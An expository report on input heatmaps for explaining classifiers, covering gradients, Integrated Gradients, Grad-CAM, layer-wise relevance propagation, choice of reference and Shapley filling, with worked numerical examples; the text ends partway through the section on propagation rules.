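# Input heatmaps: explaining classifiers of images, audio and other inputs, neural or not

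## What an input heatmap is

An input heatmap is a picture that shows how much a system's output depends on each part of one particular input. If an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", a heatmap colours the pixels by how much they contributed to that label, so the hull might be coloured strongly and the sky hardly at all. Researchers draw such maps over images, sentences, sound recordings and rows of a table, often to check whether a classifier's answer depends on relevant parts of the input. Most of the methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished system without changing it.

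The system can be treated as a function f that takes an input x, made up of parts, and returns a single real number, the score. For a classifier, the score measures the evidence for one class. A heatmap assigns a number to every part. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write that number as a function of the input, the system and the part, so a map no longer applies if the photograph changes or the classifier is retrained. Each map also applies to only one score. For text classifiers, *What is relevant in a text document?* computes one number per input variable for each possible class, so a document has as many maps as there are classes.

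The number given to each part of the input is its attribution. Attributions are usually signed, with positive values for parts that count towards the score and negative values for parts that count against it. In an example from *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, a classifier separates city scenes from everything else. Buildings and pedestrians would receive positive values, and trees would receive negative ones.

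An input heatmap doesn't require an image or a neural network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, let f be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or any other function that returns a number. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, explain a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The network predicted low strength for one mixture. According to the attributions, little cement and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag raised it. These attributions are also a heatmap when drawn as a row of red and blue bars.

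An input heatmap is a local explanation, which means it holds for one input. A global explanation describes the system as a whole, for instance by ranking the features that matter on average over a data set. The two can disagree, and Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) give an example from chemistry in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed attributions for 4,512 further compounds. One substructure, the epoxide, generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic", but among steroids almost all of its attributions were just below zero. Toxicologists had discussed this immunity of steroids since 1983. A ranking of substructures over the whole data set would have hidden that the classifier had learned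 it.

### Three questions a map may answer

"How much does the score depend on this part?" is ambiguous, and a good deal of disagreement about heatmaps comes from not noticing this. It can mean what happens to the score if the part changes very slightly, how much the part contributed to the score compared with a reference input where that part is absent or neutral, or what the score would become if the part disappeared.

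A linear score with two input parts shows how the gradient differs from the contributions. Let s = 2a − 3b + 1, and let the input be a = 4, b = 1, so the score is 6. A tiny increase in a raises the score by twice that amount, and a tiny increase in b lowers it by three times that amount. The gradient collects these rates, so it is (2, −3). For the contributions, take (0, 0) as the reference, where the score is 1. Moving a from 0 to 4 adds 8 and moving b from 0 to 1 subtracts 3, so the contributions are (8, −3). They sum to 5, the difference between the two scores. This property is called completeness.

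| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the input | 4 | 1 |
| Nudge: rate of change of the score | 2 | −3 |
| Contribution compared with (0, 0) | 8 | −3 |
| Removal: fall in the score when the part becomes 0 | 8 | −3 |

Feature b matters more by the size of the gradient, but a matters more by the size of the contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports the same reversal in another linear model. Both rankings are valid. A small change in b moves the score further than an equally small change in a, but this input contains a lot of a and not much b. Because the system is linear, the gradient is (2, −3) at every input, so it describes the rule but contains no information about this particular input.

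The last two rows of the table agree because the system is linear and removal here means replacement by the reference value. Their agreement makes it easy to treat removal and contribution as one question.

The constant 1 in the formula belongs to neither part. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide such a constant equally among the parts, which here would give 8.5 and −2.5, adding up to the full score of 6. They also warn that a correct sum is weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate. If we divided the 6 in proportion to the absolute size of each term, a would receive about 4.4 and b about 1.6. These also add up to 6, but the map is misleading because b appears to have raised a score that it lowered.

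Images make it easy to see the difference between how much changing a pixel would affect the score and how much that pixel contributes to it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) says that a gradient map of a car photograph shows "what makes this image more/less a car", whereas most people want to know what makes it a car in the first place. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a scooter photograph in which the gradient is large over stretches of empty street. The street is not evidence of a scooter, but the classifier is sensitive to those pixels because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

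These writers clearly prefer contributions, but they are not neutral, because they belong to the group that invented layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for computing contributions. One member of the group, Klaus-Robert Müller, had earlier co-written the gradient paper of Baehrens and colleagues. The nudge question is also useful. A chemist who wants to make a promising compound less toxic needs to know which change would lower the predicted toxicity, and a gradient is the natural starting point for finding it.

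Some papers use "local" and "global" in a different sense from this report. *Towards better understanding* and, following it in spirit, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) call gradients "local" attributions and comparisons with a reference "global" ones. Both kinds concern a single input, so this report calls both local explanations.

### When the system is not linear

Contribution and removal give different results when input parts act jointly. Let the score be s = ab, with a = 3, b = 2 and the reference again (0, 0). The score is 6, the reference score is 0, and the gradient is (2, 3). Setting either part to zero reduces the score to 0, so each removal lowers it by 6. The two drops add up to 12, twice the difference to be explained. Contributions that satisfy completeness must add up to 6, and an even split gives (3, 3). The three questions therefore have three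 different answers. The chapter by Samek and colleagues uses this product as an example of a function whose inputs matter only jointly. This joint dependence is called interaction, and one number per part cannot fully express it.

A gradient can also be zero for a part of the input that decides the class. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from its neighbours. Only horizontal position separates the classes. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the gradient is zero both horizontally and vertically, and the heatmap would be blank. They propose using second derivatives, which single out the horizontal direction but don't indicate left or right. This also fails where the probability is completely flat.

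Bach and colleagues object more generally that the gradient at a point has no direct relation to the score at that point. It may point towards a nearby peak of the score on the same side of the decision, while the reader wants to know what separates this input from the boundary where the classifier would change its answer. This is a sound objection to reading a gradient as a contribution, but the gradient still answers the nudge question. Contributions depend on the reference, and "Choosing the score, the input parts and the reference" covers how to pick one.

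### What a heatmap is not

A heatmap shows which parts of an input a classifier used as evidence, and these can differ from the outline of the object. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 in their 2015 paper. A map that highlights the whole digit would be of no use, because those pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Their example of a good map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the blank space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. An object's surroundings can also be evidence. When Samek and colleagues compared attributions inside and outside the box around each object, aeroplanes and sheep had most of theirs inside, while the rest of the room played a much larger part for chairs and sofas.

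An input heatmap also differs from a picture of what a neuron responds to. Activation maximisation produces such pictures by searching for an artificial input that makes the score of a chosen neuron or class as large as possible. The resulting prototype doesn't concern any particular photograph. One can also find the pattern in a real photograph that excites one neuron, or a group of neurons that detect the same feature, but that pattern may not be what the classifier depends on. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, give an example in which the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork of a car, but covering parts of the photograph showed that the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

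Displays of attention weights are easier to mistake for heatmaps because they look exactly like them. Many networks contain attention layers, which compute weights for how strongly each position should draw on every other position, and these weights are easy to plot over the input. But they describe only one intermediate step. The score also depends on what the layer takes from each position and on what later layers do with it. Bach and colleagues similarly noted that a plot of neuron activations doesn't depend on the network's higher layers. The evidence on how attention maps compare with heatmaps is in "Examining a music genre classifier".

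Finally, a heatmap does not show what causes what in the world. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal analysis, and name the confusion of the two as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high. In the concrete example, typing a larger cement figure into the table raises the network's prediction, but whether concrete mixed with more cement hardens as predicted depends on chemistry that the network may have learned well, badly or not at all. The heatmap describes the classifier even when the classifier is wrong. For example, the handwritten digits used by Baehrens and colleagues included a plain dash mislabeled as a "2". The classifier accepted it as a 2, and the explanation showed which strokes to add and which to erase to turn it into an 8.

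### Origins

Researchers explained individual decisions by leaving out parts of the input well before anyone drew a heatmap for a deep network. Baehrens and colleagues cite 1992 work by Suermondt, who measured the effect of withholding one piece of evidence from an expert system. They also cite two 2008 papers, by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which compared a classifier's predictions with and without chosen features.

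In a 2010 journal paper, Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining an individual decision by the gradient of the class probability. None of their classifiers was a neural network. For the mutation data they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to training examples and whose probabilities can be differentiated directly. For iris flowers they used a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the majority label of the most similar known flowers, and for handwritten digits a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. These last two did not supply the probabilities that the method needs, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth model to the classifier's labels and differentiated that instead. For the digits, the model and the original classifier disagreed on 2% of the test examples. They printed the results as small images, with white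 for positive and black for negative. These are signed heatmaps, though the paper does not call them that.

Heatmaps for image networks followed in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. When the square covered a pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through a network with 1,000 classes. They kept only the size of the gradient, taking the largest value among a pixel's colour channels, so their maps have no sign. They also noted that Baehrens and colleagues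 had used a similar technique earlier.

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 for both neural networks and bag-of-words classifiers. A bag-of-words classifier of images describes small patches of a photograph, matches them against a vocabulary of typical patches, and passes the counts to a support vector machine. To obtain a map, Bach and colleagues work backward through these steps, dividing the classifier's score among the vocabulary entries, then among the patches, then among the pixels that each patch covers. Input heatmaps were therefore never limited to neural networks. Bach and colleagues define a "layer" as any stage of a computation, including the stages that extract features from the image before classification.

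## Choosing the score, the input parts and the reference

Computing a heatmap requires choosing which score to explain, which parts of the input receive attributions, and which reference to compare the input with. Each choice can change the heatmap, even for the same classifier and input.

### The score

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class, also called a logit, and then turn the raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

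p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the raw score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant a raw score of 8 for "zebra", 7 for "elephant" and far less for every other class. The probabilities are then about 0.73 and 0.27. A map can explain the raw score of 8, the probability of 0.73, or the 1-point lead of zebra over elephant.

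A raw score concerns one class only. Simonyan and colleagues used it to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability of "zebra" just by lowering the scores of other classes. Similarly, a heatmap of the probability of "zebra" can give a patch credit just because the patch counts against "elephant".

Raw scores can change without affecting the decision. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the brightness of one pixel, the raw-score gradient at that pixel can be large even though the pixel doesn't affect which class wins. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for every image near a given one and still have very different maps. The argument is purely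 algebraic, and the paper doesn't show two trained networks that differ in this way.

Raw-score maps for different classes also tend to look alike. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant for which layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same map for both classes, marking both animals. *Score-CAM* (2019), which builds a map from the scores of masked copies of an image, reports a similar case with a dog and a cat. The map for "cat" also covered the dog when it was built from raw scores, but separated the two when it was built from probabilities.

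The gradient of the softmax function explains the difference. For a target class t it is

gradient of p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) × [gradient of z_t − Σ α_s × gradient of z_s]

where the sum runs over the rival classes s, and α_s is each rival's share of the probability that t leaves over. A probability map is therefore already a contrast between the target and its rivals, in which the strongest rivals count most. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the map for one is roughly the negative of the map for the other.

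Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested such contrasts on a network that recognises bird species. They took photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, used Grad-CAM, a gradient method, to map the areas that counted in favour of that species, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second species had on average 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. This share rose to 0.461 with a raw-score map and to 0.759 with a contrastive map, so the contrastive map was much better at finding what distinguishes one species from the other.

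The factor p_t (1 − p_t) is 0.25 when p_t is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p_t is 0.999, so the gradients almost vanish when the network is confident. For a single input, the factor is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map without changing the pattern. When a method adds up gradients from several inputs, the factor gives more weight to inputs where p_t is near 0.5.

Lerma and Lucas recommend raw scores for Grad-CAM and other methods prone to vanishing gradients, and probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients between a reference and the input. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) does the reverse, with probabilities for the Grad-CAM family and raw scores for the accumulating methods. It also reports that the choice matters less as the number of classes grows. Because the two sources disagree, a general rule is hard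 to defend.

The natural score for explaining why a classifier favours class a over class b is the difference between their raw scores, z_a − z_b. A positive attribution then means that part of the input favours a over b. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) interprets attributions in the same way, but for learned concepts instead of pixels. Adding the same amount to both raw scores does not change the difference, so Lerma and Lucas's objection no longer applies. The softmax denominator also cancels, so z_a − z_b equals log p_a − log p_b. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that the difference can therefore be computed even for a commercial language model that outsiders can only query, as long as it returns log-probabilities.

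Explaining one class against another requires someone to choose the rival class, and it makes a zero in the heatmap ambiguous. In a zebra-versus-elephant map, the four legs may receive zero because they are irrelevant to the network or because they are equally strong evidence for both animals. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a husky. An explanation of why the animal is a dog would mark general dog features, while an explanation of why it is a husky would mark the fur pattern or the blue eyes.

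### The input parts

A pixel is the smallest part of an image, but pixel maps are often speckled. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) looks for a set of pixels that is enough to preserve the classifier's answer, and warns that this set may be highly fragmented. Its alternative is to use superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels grouped by an image-segmentation algorithm.

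Dividing the input into finer parts also increases the computation for methods that mask it. Exact Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all orders of adding the parts, require the score for every subset of parts. Twenty parts have about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty parts. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 parts if each pixel is one part.

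Coarser parts hide opposing effects. In the earlier linear example, a contributed 8 and b contributed −3. If they form one part, it receives 5, and the heatmap doesn't show that b lowered the score.

A group's size also affects its total. A sky of 10,000 pixels with attributions of 0.001 each adds up to 10, while a wheel of 500 pixels with 0.01 each adds up to 5. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for documents, sums the attributions in each group and then scales down the larger groups in proportion to their size. That would rank the wheel above the sky, but the scaled totals no longer add up to the difference between the scores.

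The boundaries of the regions matter as much as their size. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) argues that redrawing the regions changes the problem, because it changes which regions share the credit, how many there are, and whether masking one makes sense. A region that follows colour may suit a photograph of a dog, but on a scanned invoice it could join half a column of figures to the blank margin, and masking it would not remove a meaningful item.

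People think of text as words, but language models process it as word pieces. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which a model may split into several fragments that mean little on their own. It also compares deleting a word with replacing it by a mask symbol. Deletion keeps the remaining sentence natural but shifts the later words, while a mask symbol keeps the other words in place but is unfamiliar to models trained without it.

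Scoring whole sentences or paragraphs takes even less computation, and *CafGa* (2025) also describes them as easier to interpret. It discusses one method that starts with paragraphs and subdivides only the one with the highest attribution. This method would miss a paragraph in which strong arguments for and against the answer cancel out.

The best size for the input parts can depend on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the earlier messages behind an AI agent's output, compared words with sentences on 20 conversations. A method based on average attention weights did better with sentences. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words, which raised its recall of the true sources by 0.28 on one of the two benchmarks. But using words required so many more runs of the model that *Tokengeist* chose sentences.

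When a language model writes text, each word it produces becomes an input for the next, so whoever makes the heatmap must choose whether those earlier words can receive attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding words can receive attribution, the map for "noir" concentrates on "Le chien est". If the French words are held fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, the map highlights "black". Across 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could wrongly conclude from a map that includes earlier output that the source document played no part.

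In a time series, the best choice of input parts depends on how the evidence is spread over time. A steady hum from a faulty bearing runs through the entire recording, so each moment gets a tiny share of the credit, and even one-second segments look much the same. If the signal is rewritten as a sum of frequencies, which loses no information, most of the credit goes to one frequency. A single click occupies one moment but many frequencies, so time segments suit it better. "Making maps for audio classifiers" covers representations that combine time and frequency.

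The obvious parts of a table are its columns, except when several columns encode one category. A car's colour, for example, often takes up several columns, with a 1 in the column for the actual colour and 0 in the others. These columns belong together as one part, because changing them separately can produce a car with two colours or none.

In video, masking one patch of one frame may hardly change the score, because the same object is still visible in the frames just before and after. Masking the patch in all frames as a single part removes the object. It also reduces the number of parts in a 16-frame clip with 196 patches per frame from 3,136 to 196. But the resulting heatmap cannot show when the decisive movement happened.

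### The reference

Contributions explain the difference between the input's score and the reference's score, so they depend on the choice of reference. Take s = 2a − 3b + 1 at (4, 1) again, where the score is 6, but change the reference from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where the score is 4. Only a differs between the input and the new reference, by 1, so the contributions are (2, 0) instead of (8, −3). The score still changes with b at a rate of −3, but b contributes nothing here because it has the same value in both.

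A black reference can hide the importance of black pixels. Many methods compute a pixel's attribution by multiplying its difference from the reference value by an average gradient. For a black pixel that difference is zero, so its attribution is zero however sensitive the classifier is to it. Masking with black has the same problem, because covering a black pixel with black leaves the input unchanged.

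*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts receive no credit, and notes that a reference of any single colour gives no credit to parts of that colour. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion a doctor looks for would get zero importance. An all-zero reference can also mislead with tabular data. *Visualizing the Impact* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal but receives no attribution.

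Black became popular because it seems to stand for "nothing there". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used method called integrated gradients, says the reference should convey a complete absence of signal. For images, it suggests black or random noise, adding that black may give cleaner edges. For text, it recommends replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that a black image is an outlier for most trained models, so comparing an input with it may be irrelevant.

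*Visualizing the Impact* and Sarpong and Commey discuss most of the alternatives:

| Reference for an image | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Simple, contains no object | Black pixels get no credit |
| Average image | Uses the data | Nearly uniform grey for a large photo collection, so grey pixels get little credit |
| Blurred copy | Removes detail but looks natural | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
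| Random noise | No colour always loses credit | One draw leaves random gaps, so it needs averaging |
| Most distant pixel values | Every pixel differs from its reference | Still contains much information about the image |
| Other training images | Realistic inputs | Needs many samples |
| Generated filling | Fits the surroundings | Depends on a second model, which also needs checking |

Sarpong and Commey call the zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and consider a blurred or average image more appropriate. They cite *Visualizing the Impact* for this, but that article explicitly reaches no conclusion about the best reference. It compared several on 1,000 photographs by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score fell. Noise and training images did well, and so did blur, particularly when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The comparison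 is hard to use because the result depends partly on how closely the reference matches the test's method of removing pixels. The skin cancer case is a better guide, and it suggests avoiding a reference that resembles the evidence.

### Two meanings of "absent"

When the reference is a collection of inputs instead of a single input, there are two ways to fill in a missing part. The marginal, or interventional, approach draws a value from the collection without regard to the remaining parts. The conditional, or observational, approach draws a value that fits the remaining parts. For example, if a table lists age and years of employment, and age is missing for someone with 40 years of employment, the marginal approach might insert an age of 22, while the conditional approach would insert something like 60.

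The approaches agree when the parts are statistically independent. Otherwise they can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose two inputs are always equal, both are 1 in the case at hand, and both have a mean of 0 over the data. The model returns the value of the first input and never reads the second. The average score then depends on what is known:

| Known inputs | Independent replacement | Conditional filling |
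|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row, where the second input is 1. This implies that the first is also 1, so conditional filling sets it to 1 and the model returns 1.

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Under independent replacement, input 1 contributes 1 in either order and input 2 contributes 0, so the values are (1, 0). Under conditional filling, whichever input is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so the values are (½, ½).

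Conditional filling can give credit to an input that the model never reads even when that input isn't an exact copy of the one it does read. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar model with two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree only some of the time. If they agree nine times in ten and both are 1, the difference to explain is 0.5, of which conditional filling assigns 0.2 to the unread input. The paper describes such values as misleading.

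The case for independent replacement is that it describes the model. An input that the model does not use gets a score of zero, and the map does not change merely because two columns are more strongly correlated in a new data set. Independent replacement is also much easier to compute, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, because conditional filling requires estimating how every group of parts depends on every other.

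The argument for conditional filling is that it keeps inputs realistic. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Replacing the 2 in (2, 3, 6) with 0 gives (0, 3, 6), which breaks this rule because the product of 0 and 3 is 0. The model was never trained on such a combination, so its output is an extrapolation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional filling, and describes the resulting values as measuring how much a model depends on the information in a part, rather than the part's place in the model's formula.

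Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the application, and compare credit risk with biological discovery. Someone refused a loan needs to know which entries the model uses, because changing any other entry won't affect the decision. For a biologist using a model to look for relevant genes, crediting only the genes the model uses can hide other candidates, because if two genes always vary together, the model may use just one of them by chance. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes researchers as still divided, but stating whether the map is meant to describe the model or the data resolves much of the dispute.

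Neither approach suits every audit. Suppose a lender's model ignores ethnicity but reads a postcode that predicts it. Independent replacement gives ethnicity a score of zero, which correctly describes the formula but could falsely reassure a regulator. Conditional filling gives ethnicity some credit and reveals its connection to the postcode, but a reader could wrongly accuse the lender of entering ethnicity into the model.

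### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace the assumptions to five choices: the meaning of absence, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of masked or altered inputs, and the rule for passing the score back through a network. Even a plain gradient, which needs no reference and removes nothing, requires a choice of score and depends on the input's units. The gradient for a length in metres is 100 times the gradient for the same length in centimetres, so changing units can change how a table's columns rank by gradient.

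Their reporting checklist has ten items, and four of them cover the decisions in this section. A study should state:

- the model, the input and the exact score, for example a raw class score or a probability;
- what counts as an input part, how parts were grouped, and whether the displayed values are signed, rescaled or clipped;
- the reference, or the collection of references and the number of samples from it;
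- how absent parts were filled in.

Sarpong and Commey propose the list, which is not an agreed standard. One of their examples specifies the raw score of the predicted class, individual pixels as the input parts, and a copy of the photograph blurred over 30 pixels as the reference. Reporting these choices takes only a few lines. They consider dependence on the reference a fault only if a researcher doesn't name the reference or presents the map as the only correct one. That is too lenient for the skin cancer images, because a doctor who knows that the reference was black still cannot tell from the map whether the classifier used the lesion.

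## Computing a map from gradients and backward propagation

The methods in this section need access to the inside of a system. Gradients require a differentiable score, and relevance propagation requires the weights and intermediate values of every layer. But several of these methods need only one forward and one backward pass through a network, whereas masking a photograph one pixel at a time takes a separate run for every pixel.

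### Gradients

To make a gradient map, run the network on the input, pick a score s, and use backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, to compute how fast the score changes with each input value:

R_i = ∂s/∂x_i

Here R_i is the attribution of input part i. This answers the nudge question. Multiplying by the input is a cheap way to turn the gradient into something like a contribution:

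R_i = x_i × ∂s/∂x_i

For the linear score s = 2a − 3b + 1 at (4, 1), gradient times input gives (8, −3), which is exactly how much each input contributes to the change in score from (0, 0). For the product s = ab at (3, 2), it gives (6, 6), which adds up to twice the score.

Both methods fail when a score saturates, meaning that it stops rising although the evidence keeps growing. Take

f(x) = min(x, 1)

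with an input of 2 and a reference of 0. The score climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole change in the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* builds this function as a network with one hidden unit, and warns that in practice the same problem makes gradients concentrate on irrelevant features.

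Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look like noise. Samek and colleagues attribute this to "shattered" gradients, which vary sharply between nearly identical inputs in very deep networks. They compared several methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects. For counting questions, the words that most often ranked in the top three were "the", "objects" and "things" with gradient times input, and "many", "how" and "what" with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sensible words don't prove that a map is faithful. Masking one word at a time provides better evidence that gradient times input was at fault, because it gave "how", "number" and "what".

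SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the input N times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

R_i = (1/N) × Σ ∂s/∂x_i, computed at x + noise_n

SmoothGrad takes N forward and backward passes and requires choosing a noise strength. Too little noise leaves the speckle, and too much mixes in gradients from pictures that barely resemble the original. SmoothGrad also doesn't reliably fix saturation. In the example above, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves x from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient stays near 0. A standard deviation of 1 does so about 16% of the time and gives an average of 0.16, so the result depends on the noise setting as much as on the function.

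### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows the score all the way from the reference x′ to the input x. It moves along a straight line between them, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that each part has travelled:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

For min(x, 1), the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. For the product s = ab, the average gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2) is (1, 1.5), so the attributions are (3, 3), which add up to 6, again the full change in the score. Completeness holds for any score that is differentiable almost everywhere, because adding up the rates of change along a path recovers the total change.

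A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300 points, which usually brings the total within 5% of the correct one, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores, as completeness requires, there were too few points.

In one of the paper's examples, the method helped uncover a design mistake in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which was suspicious because an atom's surroundings should matter. The network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

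The typical failures come from the reference, discussed in "Choosing the score, the input parts and the reference", and from the path. Points along the line are often inputs the system would never be given, such as a dimmed photograph or a mixture of a word with nothing. The path also determines how the credit is divided. Consider the score min(a, b) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Along the straight line a is always smaller than b, so Integrated Gradients gives a a credit of 1 and b a credit of 0. This zero doesn't mean that b is irrelevant, because setting b to 0 would lower the score to 0. Shapley values give each part ½. *Axiomatic Attribution* reasonably calls the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

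The reason to use a straight line is that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can do this too.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM doesn't go back to the pixels at all. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A_k of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes

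α_k = average over all cells of ∂s/∂A_k

map(cell) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(cell))

Each feature map gets one weight, α_k, that measures how much its pattern raises the score on average. The method adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero, and stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

Suppose two feature maps have three cells each. The first has values (4, 0, 2) and a weight of 0.5, and the second has values (0, 3, 2) and a weight of −1. Their weighted sum is (2, −3, −1), and setting the negative values to zero gives the final map, (2, 0, 0). The third cell contained evidence both for and against the class, but the map shows neither.

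Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The main drawback is low resolution. The last feature maps often have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, and stretching them produces smooth blobs that look more precise than they are. The heatmap also has no negative values, and its values don't add up to the score.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts at the output with the score itself, called relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units of the layer below that, until it reaches the input. The general formula is

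R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_l z_lk) × R_k, where z_jk = x_j × w_jk

Unit k has relevance R_k. In the forward pass, unit j contributed z_jk to unit k, which is j's value times the weight of the connection. Unit j receives a share of R_k in proportion to this contribution, and its own relevance is the sum of its shares from all the units above. If no unit has a constant term, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

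The rules differ in how they compute the shares. For example, the unit h = max(0, a − b) outputs 1 when a = 3 and b = 2. This kind of unit, which outputs zero instead of a negative number, is called a ReLU and is very common in image networks. The output of 1 is also the relevance to be divided between a and b, which contribute 3 and −2.

| Rule | Share for input j | Result for (a, b) | Where to use it |
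|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | z_j / Σz | (3, −2) | Simple functions, such as the very last layers |
| Epsilon | z_j / (Σz + ε), here with ε = 0.25 | (2.4, −1.6) | Fully connected layers near the output, some text networks |
| Gamma | As basic, after multiplying positive weights by 1 + γ, here with γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | Convolutional layers |
| Positive-only | z_j / Σz over positive contributions only | (1, 0) | Convolutional layers, or a first attempt on a new ReLU network |

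(If the sum is negative, the epsilon rule subtracts ε instead, to keep the denominator away from zero.)

The recommendations in the last column come from Samek and colleagues. The four maps are of the same unit at the same input, but they differ on whether b matters. The basic rule attributes a decrease of 2 to b. The positive-only rule omits this decrease, although the output would have been 3 without b.

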